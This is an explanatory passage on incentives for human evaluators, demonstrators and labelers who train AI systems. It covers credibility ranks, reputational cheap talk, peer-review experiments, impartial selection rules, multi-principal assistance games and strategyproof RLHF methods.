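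The attribution problem is an extreme case of noise. When Maya and Leo contradict each other and share one result, neither is worse off for lying.

Sometimes following advice prevents people from finding out whether it was right. If Leo's criticism stops the robot from pulling into short gaps, nobody learns whether it would have crashed. Camara and Dupuis modelled an expert whose audience learns more about the truth when it already thinks well of the thing the expert is judging. In their model, the expert communicates less when the audience starts out pessimistic, and a higher initial reputation can make the expert less credible. For a driving robot, this suggests testing some criticised behaviour in simulation, so that a respected critic's warnings are still checked when everyone heeds them.

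### The last round

Leo, like Ana in the canteen, has no reason to be honest in a round he knows is the last, and he loses little by lying in the few rounds before it. With φ = 0.2, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, he lies in any checkable round among the final ten and is honest before that, however long training lasts. If φ were at the minimum of 0.105, he would never be honest, because any fixed end date makes his rank worth slightly too little to keep him honest.

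Selten's chain-store game is a harsher version of this problem. A chain faces a possible competitor in one town after another, and it wants to scare off the later ones by fighting the first. It has no reason to fight in the last town, where nobody is left to scare. The competitor in the next-to-last town can work this out, so fighting there is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small amount of doubt about what the chain wants is enough to make a tough reputation worth having again. The ranks keep some of their effect even without such doubt, because the robot applies a fixed rule and doesn't reason about Leo's motives.

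The simplest remedy is to end training at random. If each round has a 5% chance of being the last, even a perfectly patient Leo discounts the future at δ = 0.95, and he can't exploit the final rounds because he doesn't know when they will come. A designer could instead withhold part of an evaluator's pay until the last critiques have been checked against later drives.

### Silence and new names

Suppose one of Leo's own recorded actions leads to a crash. Honest criticism would weaken his style and false praise would lower his rank, so he may prefer to give no feedback. Da Silva's rule changes a rank only after a critique, so by staying silent Leo forgoes the α he could have earned, half of what he would lose by lying. Under the proportional penalty he loses nothing by staying silent, so that penalty deters false praise but doesn't get the designer the criticism.

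A person can steer a good deal without saying anything false. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models players who build a reputation for keeping their word. Even the honest type, who always does what they announced, chooses strategically what to announce. To stop evaluators from steering by staying silent, the robot's designer could require a critique of every run and treat silence as a wrong answer. That would force unsure evaluators to guess, unless they could answer with a probability, such as 0.5 if they had noticed nothing.

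In a crowd of online evaluators, unlike in a family, people can escape a lowered rank by signing up under a new name. Suppose newcomers start at rank 1. With φ = 0.105, an evaluator at rank 1 who lies falls to 0.895, but can return to 1 by leaving and signing up again. To deter this, the designer can check identities or make newcomers wait. In the model with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, a newcomer loses 0.93 over two rounds without any influence, slightly less than the gain of 1 from the lie. Over three rounds the loss is 1.35, which is enough to deter the lie.

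A waiting period is also a way of starting small, which economists have found useful when trust is uncertain. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied repeated advice between two parties, where only the listener knows how far their interests conflict and one party controls how much is at stake. When the possible conflict is large, the stakes grow over time in the equilibria they examined. In a training scheme, though, a waiting period wastes good feedback from honest newcomers.

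### Honest critics who distort what they say

So far, Leo has lied to promote his style. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) showed that an adviser with no such motive may also lie.

Morris's model has two periods. In each, the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an adviser gets a hint that is right more than half the time but not always. The adviser reports 0 or 1. The decision maker wants an action as close as possible to the truth, so they set it equal to the probability that the truth is 1. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad adviser always wants a higher action. After each decision everyone sees the truth, and the decision maker revises the probability that the adviser is good.

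A bad adviser reports 1 more often than a good one, so reporting 1 lowers an adviser's credibility even if the report proves correct. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and hints are right 75% of the time. A good adviser reports the hint honestly, and a bad one always says 1. If a good adviser reports 1 and the truth is 1, the estimated probability that they are good falls from 50% to 43%. If the truth is 0, it falls to 20%. Reporting 0 would raise it to 100%, whatever the truth.

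A good adviser who sees a 1 therefore has to choose between helping now and being believed later. Morris proved that if the second period matters enough, the adviser conveys no information in the first. The adviser withholds the truth for an unselfish reason, which is to make sure the decision maker will still listen on more important occasions.

Da Silva's rule avoids this trap because the ranks depend on results, not on whose style an evaluator praised. A designer could easily bring the problem back by adding a bias detector that lowers the rank of anyone who often criticises the rival style. An honest Leo would then have to praise some of Maya's dangerous manoeuvres to prove he was fair. Worry about reputation also makes bad advisers less biased and helps the decision maker learn whom to trust. Either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice, so Morris doesn't conclude that decision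 makers should ignore reputation.

The result depends on people suspecting the adviser of a bias in one particular direction. Morris found that good advisers can be honest again if an adviser is equally likely to be biased either way, though this depends on there being only two possible reports. Everybody knows which way Leo leans, but people often don't know which way an anonymous evaluator leans. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) found conditions under which concern for their reputation instead leads unbiased experts to take the unpopular position.

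Morris also assumed that the decision maker cannot promise to reward accuracy or follow a fixed rule. A designer can do both, since the rule for updating ranks is a program that the evaluators can read before they start. This is an advantage over human institutions, provided the designer doesn't quietly change the rule later.

### Critics who want to look well informed

Even evaluators who don't care about the machine's behaviour may distort their reports. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modelled an expert whose only aim is to seem well informed. The expert receives a signal about the state of the world, and more able experts receive more accurate signals. The expert then sends a message to someone who later sees what happened and uses it to revise their opinion of the expert's ability.

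In the simplest version there are two possible outcomes and two signals. If experts are right 75% of the time on average, honesty is an equilibrium only when each outcome had a probability between 25% and 75% to begin with. Suppose that nine drives in ten end without a crash, and that Leo notices something that makes him expect one. Given his 75% reliability, the chance of a safe drive is still

0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 75%.

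If a critic who cares about his reputation notices something that raises the risk of a crash from 10% to 25%, he still gives no warning, because he looks better on average if he predicts a safe drive. A rank that rises for a correct prediction and falls by the same amount for a wrong one also has this flaw. Designers most need to hear about rare dangers, which such a critic has the most reason to leave out.

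Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that when signals vary continuously, full honesty is impossible for almost all combinations of prior beliefs and the value experts put on reputation. In their main examples, experts shift their reports towards what everyone expected, because an extreme report suggests a poor signal. There are exceptions, such as when a signal makes one outcome overwhelmingly likely or when nobody has a prior expectation to lean towards.

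Some information does get through. In *Professional Advice*, a companion paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that in equilibrium experts send at most two messages, which convey the direction of what they know but not its strength. If so, a designer who replaces thumbs up and thumbs down with a ten-point scale learns nothing more from people who care only about looking competent. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test that supports part of the theory, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. They also saw behaviour that the standard theory hadn't predicted.

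A proper scoring rule removes this distortion for someone who wants only a good score, because Leo can then report the 25% risk of a crash instead of picking one outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that money could restore truthfulness in their model. They also cite earlier work by Bayarri and DeGroot, in which multiplying weights by a measure of accuracy failed to encourage honesty. Each expert's weight was multiplied by the probability the expert had given to the actual outcome, and experts gained the most weight by reporting something other than what they believed.

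### The conditions for a truthful critiquing equilibrium

In this model the 2009 rules are not enough to make honesty pay, because they use a fixed penalty, leave trade-off rounds unchecked and let both parents share one result. Leo's gain from a lie depends only on his own rank, so if the rules are right for him, he does best to be honest whatever Maya reports. The following conditions together are enough for every evaluator to critique honestly:

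- The evaluators agree which direction is better for each aspect the robot measures.
- The robot credits each result to the person whose critique caused it, and luck rarely reverses the result.
- Rank brings its holder something besides the chance to favour their own style, such as pay.
- Nobody can tell in advance which critiques a result will check.
- A lie that a result exposes costs a fixed fraction of the liar's rank, and φλ*w*δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, with some margin for noise.
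- Nobody knows which round is the last, or the designer holds back enough pay to cover the final rounds.
- Staying silent costs as much as a wrong critique.
- Starting again under a new name costs at least as much as keeping the damaged rank.
- The ranks depend on results alone and not on whose style someone praised.
- Evaluators who are unsure can state a probability, and the robot scores it with a proper scoring rule.

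## The Art Exhibition Game: how people judge the work of rivals

In the model, Leo lies whenever lying benefits him. Real people may be more honest, or may not notice the opportunity. Researchers have tested this on people who make things and then judge one another's work.

### Drawing for money

In peer review, scientists judge each other's papers before journals publish them. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) built a small laboratory imitation of this system to study how competition affects it, which they describe in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*. Participants drew images with a computer program and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round they also scored three other people's images from 0 to 10, without knowing who had made them. Images with high scores went on display and earned their makers money. There were 144 participants, according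 to Balietti's article for The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*.

The study mainly compared two ways of paying participants. Without competition, every displayed image earned a fixed sum, while with competition, the artists whose images were displayed split the reward. For example, if an exhibition had 12 francs to give and three images were good enough to show, each artist would get 4. If one of those artists, acting as a reviewer, got another's image rejected, the remaining two would get 6 each. Reviewers therefore had a reason to mark down images submitted to the same exhibition as their own. The notes to the game's source code list four treatments for the 2016 study, because the researchers ran both kinds of payment with random and with non-random assignment of reviewers.

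In the Art Exhibition Game, participants gave direct competitors lower scores than they gave other people when the winners split the prize, but scored the two groups about equally when every winner got the same sum. Olckers and Walsh (2024) report this result in *Manipulation and peer mechanisms*, a survey of systems in which the competitors for a prize also decide who wins it. The difference is good evidence that the money caused the low scores. If reviewers had simply been harder on images in the exhibition they knew best, they would have scored them lower in both conditions.

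*Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production* (Balietti and Riedl, 2021) uses the 2016 study's definition of a self-interested, or "strategic", review as one that gives a direct competitor less than 0.5 out of 10. The definition is crude because some images may deserve a 0, and because it misses a reviewer who lowers an honest 7 to a 4, which takes a full point off an average of three reviews.

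Balietti and Riedl also quote an effect size of *d* = 0.38 from the 2016 study, which they used to decide how many people to recruit. An effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. At 0.38, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 61% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve. Balietti and Riedl don't say which outcome the figure describes, so it can't be taken as a measure of how harshly rivals marked each other.

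Reviewers also agreed with each other less under competition. This is weaker evidence of sabotage, because competition also made the images more varied, and people may honestly disagree more about unusual pictures.

To check quality independently, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings from 620 people online who had no stake in the game. By these ratings, competition did not make the images significantly more creative on average. It did raise the rejection rate, by 20% according to RealKM's *Brain power* (2016), and the extra rejections included good work as well as bad. With the fixed payment, more poor images were accepted.

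### Bigger prizes and subtler marks

Balietti and Riedl later ran a version of the game online and analysed the results of 171 players, who played in groups of nine. In some groups, three identical exhibitions each awarded two prizes of 250 tokens per round. In others, the top exhibition awarded one prize of 500, the middle one two of 250 and the bottom one four of 125. Both versions were competitive and offered a total of 1,500 tokens per round.

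Strategic reviews were about equally common in the two versions. With unequal prizes, though, they were concentrated in the top exhibition, and players rated its reviews the least fair. A credibility rank could miss this pattern, because an evaluator who slants only the few judgements they care about most can still have a good record overall.

Olckers and Walsh collect similar evidence from outside the art game. In a study of 432 employees, people gave lower grades to colleagues who were eligible for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of colleagues who weren't. In a field experiment with 1,345 entrepreneurs in India, the entrepreneurs' reports about one another were much less accurate when the reports could influence who got a business grant. The entrepreneurs also ranked friends and relatives higher, so they cared about more than their own chances.

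A laboratory study by Carpenter and colleagues comes closest to the problem of checkable and uncheckable claims. Students printed letters, sealed them in envelopes and addressed them by hand. Each then counted the letters of seven others and rated their quality. When a bonus depended on these reports, students undercounted their rivals' letters and marked down the quality, but they relied more on the quality ratings to hurt their rivals. A false count is easier to disprove than a low opinion of somebody's handwriting, because anyone can recount the letters. Ben's reports on chipped plates and on emptying the dishwasher differ in the same way.

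### Can a designer catch it?

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, tried to detect manipulation from the rankings alone. To get examples, they told 55 students on a graduate course to cheat. The experiment therefore shows how people manipulate rankings, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

Each student played as one of 20 competitors, with a secret value from 1 to 20, and saw the values of four others. An honest student would rank those four from highest to lowest. A program combined everyone's rankings into a final order, and each student's goal was to finish as high in it as possible. The students played against honest bots for four rounds and against each other in the fifth.

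At first, half the students whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the true order, which on average gains nothing. Most soon found a better strategy, ranking their closest competitors last. A student with the value 10 who sees 16, 12, 7 and 2 would rank them, from first to last, 2, 16, 7, 12. The competitor at 2 is no threat and the one at 16 is out of reach, so ranking them high does the student little harm.

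The test for manipulation compares each student's final position with the average position they would have had if they had ranked the same four people at random. The program then shuffles who owns which value and repeats the calculation many times. If the real owners benefit from their own rankings more than nearly all the shuffled owners do, the test flags manipulation. It is designed to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

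| Round | Opponents | Reversed the true order | Put closest rivals last | Detected, with honest rankings for comparison | Detected, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest bots | 50% | 37% | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | Honest bots | 33% | 53% | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | Honest bots | 5% | 93% | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | Honest bots | 3% | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | Each other | 6% | 78% | 9% | 8% |

By round 4, the test detected the manipulation every time when it had impartial rankings to compare against. Without them, it compared each student's ranking with those of other students who were also cheating, and it nearly always failed. Stelmakh and colleagues attributed the poor result in round 5 to an unlucky assignment of who ranked whom.

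This test has two limitations for setting credibility ranks. Its result covers the whole group, so a designer would learn that someone is cheating but not whose rank to lower. It also assumes that people's honest opinions of others' work are unrelated to their own work. That is reasonable for secret numbers, but Ben's honest marks may favour loads like his own, and the test could wrongly flag them as manipulation.

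### Judging people and judging a machine

All these participants judged other people or their work, and most of them competed for money or promotion. Maya and Leo judge a robot that has learned from both of them, and they stand to win influence over how it drives. The art game also barred people from reviewing their own images, so it measured how they treat rivals but not how they rate their own work. Its reviewers didn't know whose image they were looking at, but hiding names would make little difference for Maya and Leo, since each can recognise the other's driving from the way the car pulls out.

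Group size probably matters too. Each of the roughly 40 contractors who taught InstructGPT would struggle to recognise their own influence in an answer and would gain little by rewarding it. Sabotage seems more likely among a handful of demonstrators whose styles are easy to tell apart.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether annotators favour a model trained on their own demonstrations. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train one model with a person's demonstrations and another without them, show that person unlabelled outputs from both, and compare the person's marks with those of people who gave no demonstrations. To separate taste from strategy, they could tell only half the annotators that their marks would shape the final model. Until someone runs this experiment, the case for self-favouring in machine training rests on analogy, though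 the analogy with small groups of known rivals is fairly close.

### Taking away the motive

Credibility ranks penalise evaluators for lies that a result exposes. Another approach is to use a rule under which lying can't help the liar, so nobody needs to track who has been honest. Olckers and Walsh call a rule impartial if no participant's report can change their own chance of winning. For people who care only about that chance, impartiality is the same as strategyproofness.

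The usual rule, which selects whoever gets the highest marks, is not impartial, because those who miss out could have gained by marking down those who got in. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) points out that many scientific conferences use it anyway.

Suppose six canteen workers have each loaded a dishwasher, and the manager will choose one of them as the robot's official teacher, a job with a bonus. Each worker nominates the two colleagues they think best. To make the choice impartial, the manager uses a partition rule, which splits the six at random into two groups and counts only nominations for someone in the other group. A coin toss then decides between the most-nominated worker in each group.

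| Worker | Group | Nominates | All nominations received | Received from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | Ben, Dev | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 1 | Ana, Ben | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | Ben, Ema | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | Ana, Dev | 4 | 3 |
| Ema | 2 | Ana, Dev | 1 | 1 |
| Finn | 2 | Ana, Ben | 0 | 0 |

If the manager counted all nominations, Ana and Ben would tie at 4 and toss a coin. Ben could win outright by withdrawing his nomination of Ana, and she could do the same to him. If both did, they would fall to 3 each and tie with Dev, leaving them worse off than if they had been honest.

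Under the partition rule, Ana leads group 1 and Ben leads group 2. Ben can still hurt Ana by withholding his nomination, which would leave her tied with Dev. But he gains nothing by doing so, because Ana, Carla and Dev alone decide whether he leads group 2, and if he does, he has a 50% chance against whoever leads group 1.

### What impartiality costs

The rule discards information. If the manager's draw had put Ana, Ben and Carla together, Dev would have led the other group and had an even chance of the job, even though he had three nominations and Ana and Ben had four each.

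Even if all six workers agreed on who was best, the best would win only half the time, because of the coin toss. The second-best would win 30% of the time, the third-best 15% and the fourth-best 5%. Choosing two teachers, one from each group, removes the coin toss, but the best two workers still land in the same group in 40% of draws, and one of them then misses out. Olckers and Walsh describe a remedy that uses more groups and lets the marks from outside each group determine how many winners it gets.

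Researchers measure the loss by comparing the winner's nominations with those of the most-nominated person. With two equal groups, the winner is guaranteed at least a quarter as many on average, and the result is usually better. About half of the most-nominated person's nominations come from the other group, and the leader of that person's group has at least that many. That leader wins the toss half the time, which gives the quarter.

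Fischer and Klimm found a rule that guarantees one half. The organiser goes through the candidates in random order and counts each person's nomination only after that person can no longer win. No impartial rule can guarantee more than a half if people are free to nominate nobody. To see why, suppose Ana and Ben are the only candidates and nominate each other. One of them, say Ana, wins at most half the time. If she withdraws her nomination, an impartial rule can't change her chance of winning, even though she is now the only candidate with a nomination. This argument doesn't apply if everyone has to nominate someone, but *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) shows that even then no impartial rule can guarantee more than three quarters.

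Organisers can do better if they don't insist on a fixed number of winners. *PeerNomination* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) describes an impartial rule that doesn't use fixed groups and was more accurate than earlier rules in the paper's tests.

Under an impartial rule, Ben can't gain by lying about Ana, but he also has no incentive to be honest or to look carefully at her work. Olckers and Walsh note that this indifference can lead to bad outcomes, and an organiser may have to add an incentive, such as a bonus for reviewers who agree with the others. The rule also doesn't stop Ben from helping a friend in the other group.

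### Why one shared policy is different

The partition rule works because the prize can go to one person without affecting what the others care about. If Ben wants only the bonus and doesn't win it, he doesn't care which colleague does. But Maya and Leo are training a single policy that will affect them both, so a critique could leave its author's interests unaffected only if it didn't change how the robot drives.

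A designer might try to copy the partition rule by letting each parent critique only the other's recorded actions. Suppose the robot holds one of Maya's pairs and one of Leo's for a four-second gap, each with a confidence of 1. Leo criticises Maya's pair, and its confidence falls to 0.8. His own pair stays at 1, though he gave no feedback on it, so the robot now prefers his action, which is to wait.

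With more demonstrators, the problem is less obvious but still there. Suppose Ben judges only the loads from group 1, and Ana packs tightly while Dev, like Ben, leaves gaps. If the developers train a reward model on the marks, Ben's praise for Dev leads it to give higher scores to every load with gaps, including loads the robot learned from Ben.

The designer could toss a coin to pick one group, then train the robot only on that group's demonstrations, using the other group's marks. That would waste half the demonstrations, and if the coin picked group 1, Ben would still want the robot to learn from Dev rather than Ana. A partition rule can fairly award a bonus for the best demonstration, but if the same marks also train the robot, Ben has as much reason to slant them as before.

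## Demonstrators and labelers who want the trained model to suit them

Ben loses nothing by slanting his marks, but to mislead the robot with a demonstration, he has to load the dishwasher himself in a way he dislikes. If he dislikes that enough, he may demonstrate honestly without any rank or rule to make him.

### The bandit apprentice

An assistance game models a robot that works for a person but doesn't know at first what the person wants, and has to infer it from what they do. With only one person, both benefit if the robot learns what that person wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different wishes. The robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, but each person cares only about their own, so a person can gain by misleading the robot.

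Their simplest example is the bandit apprentice. In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options with different payoffs. Here, people choose first and receive a payoff from every choice. The robot sees what they chose but not how much they liked it, and then makes a choice that affects everybody.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each load one dishwasher while the robot watches. They can pack it tightly, leave gaps, or mix the two methods. The robot counts each demonstration as one vote and adopts the method with the most votes, choosing at random in a tie. A load is worth 0.5 to Ben if it is gapped, 0.4 if mixed and 0.1 if tight. He knows that Ana will demonstrate the tight method and Carla the mixed one.

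| Ben demonstrates | Payoff from his own load | Robot's method | Expected payoff from one robot load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gapped, his favourite | 0.5 | Three-way tie | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| Mixed | 0.4 | Mixed | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Ben gains 0.067 from the robot's load by siding with Carla but loses 0.1 on his own load, so he does better to be honest. If the robot does two loads, he gains 0.133, which is more than he loses, so he does better to give the misleading demonstration.

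Asking for more demonstrations raises the cost of misleading the robot. Let *R* be a person's payoff from their favourite option and Δ the gap between that and their next-best option. If they make *T* demonstrations and show something other than their favourite in more than a share *s* of them, they lose more than *sT*Δ. A single choice by the robot can gain them at most *R*. Fickinger and colleagues proved that misleading the robot this often is a mistake, whatever the others do, if

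*T* > *R*/(*s*Δ).

For Ben, *R* is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1. With *s* = 0.5 the limit is 10, so if he makes more than ten demonstrations, he will show his real favourite method most often.

This result assumes that the robot acts only once. If it does 100 loads, the same argument calls for more than 1,000 demonstrations from each person. That figure is cautious because it allows for the largest conceivable gain. In this example, Ben would gain 6.7 over the 100 loads. To do so, he would have to mislead the robot in just over half his demonstrations, losing 0.1 each time, so about 130 demonstrations would keep him honest. Even that is far more than a designer would want, since the point of training a robot is to demonstrate a task a few times and then leave it to do the task for years.

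### How far the cost goes

In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) expressed the loss from a misleading demonstration as a weight, β, which measures how much people care about the direct results of their demonstrations compared with what the robot does later. If people choose a single option and payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, a person who makes a misleading choice loses at least β and gains at most *M*. Honesty is therefore best under any training method if β is greater than *M*.

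A smaller β also helps. The researchers considered a vote like the one in the canteen, where a person's payoffs could be any three numbers that add up to 1. One third of these possible payoffs would give the person a reason to mislead the robot in some situation when β = 0, compared with one ninth when β = 1.

The guarantee depends on a clear gap between a person's favourite option and the next best, and many choices have no such gap. Say Leo wants the robot to drive at 40 km/h, Maya demonstrates 60, and the robot drives at the average of the two demonstrations. Leo can get what he wants by demonstrating 20. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a common family of training methods has this weakness, because the robot matches the average of certain measurable features across all the demonstrations. They also wrote a program that quickly finds the misleading demonstration that helps the demonstrator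 most.

Driving at 20 would annoy Leo. If his annoyance is the square of the distance from 40, and he cares equally about his own drive and the robot's (β = 1), his best demonstration is 36. At β = 10 it is 39.5. As β rises, his best demonstration gets closer to the honest 40 but never reaches it, because driving very slightly off 40 barely annoys him and still changes the robot's speed.

Even honest demonstrations leave out information the robot needs. Suppose the tight, mixed and gapped methods are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. Each demonstrates their favourite, so the robot never sees the mixed method, which has the highest total value, 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people carry out each option only once, so that they work down their list from best to worst. An option gets 1 point from each person who ranks it first, 1/2 from each who ranks it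 second and 1/3 from each who ranks it third. About half the time, the robot then picks at random with each option equally likely, and otherwise it picks with probability proportional to points. The randomness guarantees a minimum level of total satisfaction, but in this example the robot would choose the mixed method only about 30% of the time.

The researchers also point to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. That seems plausible, but it helps only with feedback that people give while doing something else. A labeler loses nothing by clicking on the worse of two answers, so β is close to zero for labels.

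### Overstating a feature nobody cares about

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied labelers in this position. In their model, *k* labelers each compare *n* pairs of outputs that the developer has chosen. Every output has *d* measurable features, and a labeler's satisfaction with it is a weighted sum of them. Honest labelers choose between two outputs with the probabilities that their true weights imply, under the formula InstructGPT's reward model used. Dishonest labelers make up different weights and label as if those were their own. The developer wants the policy that gives labelers the highest average satisfaction.

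Say five people are training a chatbot that can answer in two ways. Four of them care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.25. The fifth, Nina, cares only about politeness, with a weight of 1, the largest the developer allows. Nobody cares about bullet points.

| | Accuracy | Politeness | Bullet points | True total satisfaction | Total if Nina claims to want bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
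| Answer A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

If Nina always picks the output with more bullet points, the developer concludes that she gives bullet points a weight of 1 and trains the chatbot to give answer B. Her own satisfaction rises from 0 to 0.1, but total satisfaction falls from 9 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues used an example like this to show that a single strategic labeler can ruin the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each labeler's preferences and maximises a cautious estimate of total satisfaction.

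The trick works partly because the other four have mild preferences. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall strength, answer A would have a total of 36 and Nina's claim would make no difference. But then the developer would no longer know how strongly each person cares, and labelers could still misstate which features they like. Labelers can also pretend to hate whatever a rival likes, which works even against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect the least satisfied labeler.

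### Why full strategyproofness costs so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof training method can do very badly. With *k* labelers, the policy it produces achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best policy would give. For 40 labelers, about as many as trained InstructGPT, that is at most one fortieth.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting from the 1970s. The theorem applies when voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win. Under those conditions, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't involve chance is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. With two candidates, a simple majority vote is strategyproof, since nobody gains by voting for the candidate they like less.

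The argument turns a training method into a voting rule. It replaces the candidates in any election with possible answers to a single prompt, each with a feature that no other answer has. Each labeler has a weight of 1 on their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 on their second choice, and almost nothing on the rest. The winner is the candidate whose answer the training method picks. If no labeler can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying under this voting rule, so the rule must be a dictatorship or restrict the winner to two candidates.

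Both are bad for the labelers. Suppose there are five of them and the first is the dictator.

| Answer | Worth to labeler 1 | Worth to each of the other four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's favourite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone else's favourite | 0.99 | 1 | 4.99 |

The method has to choose the first answer, which gives about a fifth of the satisfaction available, even though labeler 1 would be almost as happy with the second. A method that considers only two answers does even worse if everybody likes a third.

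If the method picks a labeler at random and gives that person their favourite, nobody has a reason to lie, but the total value to the labelers can be much lower than under another choice. Suppose five labelers have five different favourites, each worthless to everyone else, and all of them value the same second choice at 0.99. The random method gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would have given 4.95.

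These are worst cases, and real labelers agree much more. The theorem also applies only if people could hold any preferences at all. A developer who knows something about which preferences are possible, or how the options are related, may be able to avoid its result.

### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues found one by assuming that the developer can adjust every feature independently. A chatbot could then be as funny as possible and as short as possible, or as funny as possible and as long as possible, with every level in between also available. Mathematically, the achievable combinations of features fill a box. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's actual choices most probable.)

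1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that person's comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well. The range narrows as the labeler makes more comparisons.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across the labelers. Since every labeler has a range of possible weights, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score each policy using whichever of these medians makes it look worst.
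5. Choose the policy with the best score.

The median is the main protection against labelers who exaggerate. Suppose three labelers give humour weights of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is 0.23 and the median is 0.3. Both are positive, so the chatbot should be funny. If the first labeler exaggerates to −1, the average falls to −0.03, which would make the chatbot serious, but the median stays at 0.3. The second labeler could change the median but has no reason to, because it already has the sign that labeler wants.

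Only the sign matters, because the developer can turn each feature all the way up or down without affecting the others. In effect, the labelers hold a separate majority vote on each feature, between "more" and "less". The method avoids the impossibility result by splitting one choice among many policies into a series of choices between two options.

If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. With a limited number of comparisons, an estimation error can give a weight the wrong sign, and a labeler may gain a little by guarding against that. The researchers proved that, with high probability, the gain from lying is at most proportional to

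κ√(*d*/*n*),

ignoring a logarithmic factor. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit. The factor κ measures how well a labeler's comparisons cover everything the chatbot might do. If Nina has compared only short answers, the developer knows little about her views on long ones, and she has more room to mislead. Developers usually need good coverage only of the best policy, but here they need it for all policies, because a lie could push the chatbot towards any of them. At least Nina can't affect κ herself, since the developer chooses which pairs she sees.

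The researchers also proved an upper bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The bound has two parts, which grow in proportion to √(*d*/*k*) and *k*√(*d*/*n*) if the coverage stays the same. Adding labelers shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. A developer who doubles the number of labelers has to ask each for four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

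The first part relies on the median getting close to the average as the number of labelers grows. That happens if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but it may not if they are lopsided. Suppose nine in ten labelers like jokes slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and the rest find them very upsetting, with a weight of −2. The average is −0.11, so the chatbot should not joke, but the median stays at 0.1 however many labelers the developer recruits in these proportions.

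The assumption that features are independent is harder to accept, because safer driving usually takes longer. If a car could minimise crashes and journey time independently, it would do both, and Maya and Leo would have only style to argue about. Chatbot developers face similar trade-offs, for example when the most helpful answer to a question would also help someone do harm. The method best suits matters of style, such as humour and length, that a developer can adjust separately.

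### Exaggeration when nobody records who said what

The median method requires a record of who gave each label, but in ordinary RLHF developers pool all the labels anonymously. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examined the incentives when labels are pooled this way. They too assume that satisfaction is a weighted sum of features. Their trained model chooses between two answers at a time, and the questions it gets in use are like those in its training.

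They found that anonymous RLHF has the same effect on people's satisfaction as answering each question by picking a labeler at random and copying their label. Nina's influence therefore depends on how consistently she labels. Suppose she prefers answer A to answer B by one point, so she would honestly choose A 73% of the time, and the other four labelers choose it 30% of the time on average.

| How Nina labels | How often she chooses A | How often the trained model chooses A |
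|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 73% | 39% |
| As if she preferred A by two points | 88% | 42% |
| Always A | 100% | 44% |

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a labeler with some influence can always gain a little more by exaggerating her preferences further, so no report is best for her. The rare exceptions include a labeler who is exactly indifferent on a question.

Whether this counts as lying depends on where the 73% comes from. If Nina sometimes misreads an answer, she can't choose to be more consistent. If she has a mild preference and can tell which answer she prefers, most people would say she is being honest when she picks it every time. In this model she also never gains by choosing an answer she likes less. But the developer loses information about how strong her preference is, because a slight preference looks like a strong one.

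When labelers are already perfectly consistent, they can't exaggerate their preferences, because each label is only a vote for one answer or the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that anonymous RLHF is strategyproof in this limiting case, and showed that it comes close to the limit when labelers have clear preferences on every question.

This reassuring result depends on the trained model choosing each answer about as often as the labelers did. Many developers instead train the model until it nearly always gives the answer with the highest score. A small change in the labels can then reverse its behaviour completely, and tricks like Nina's bullet points may work again.

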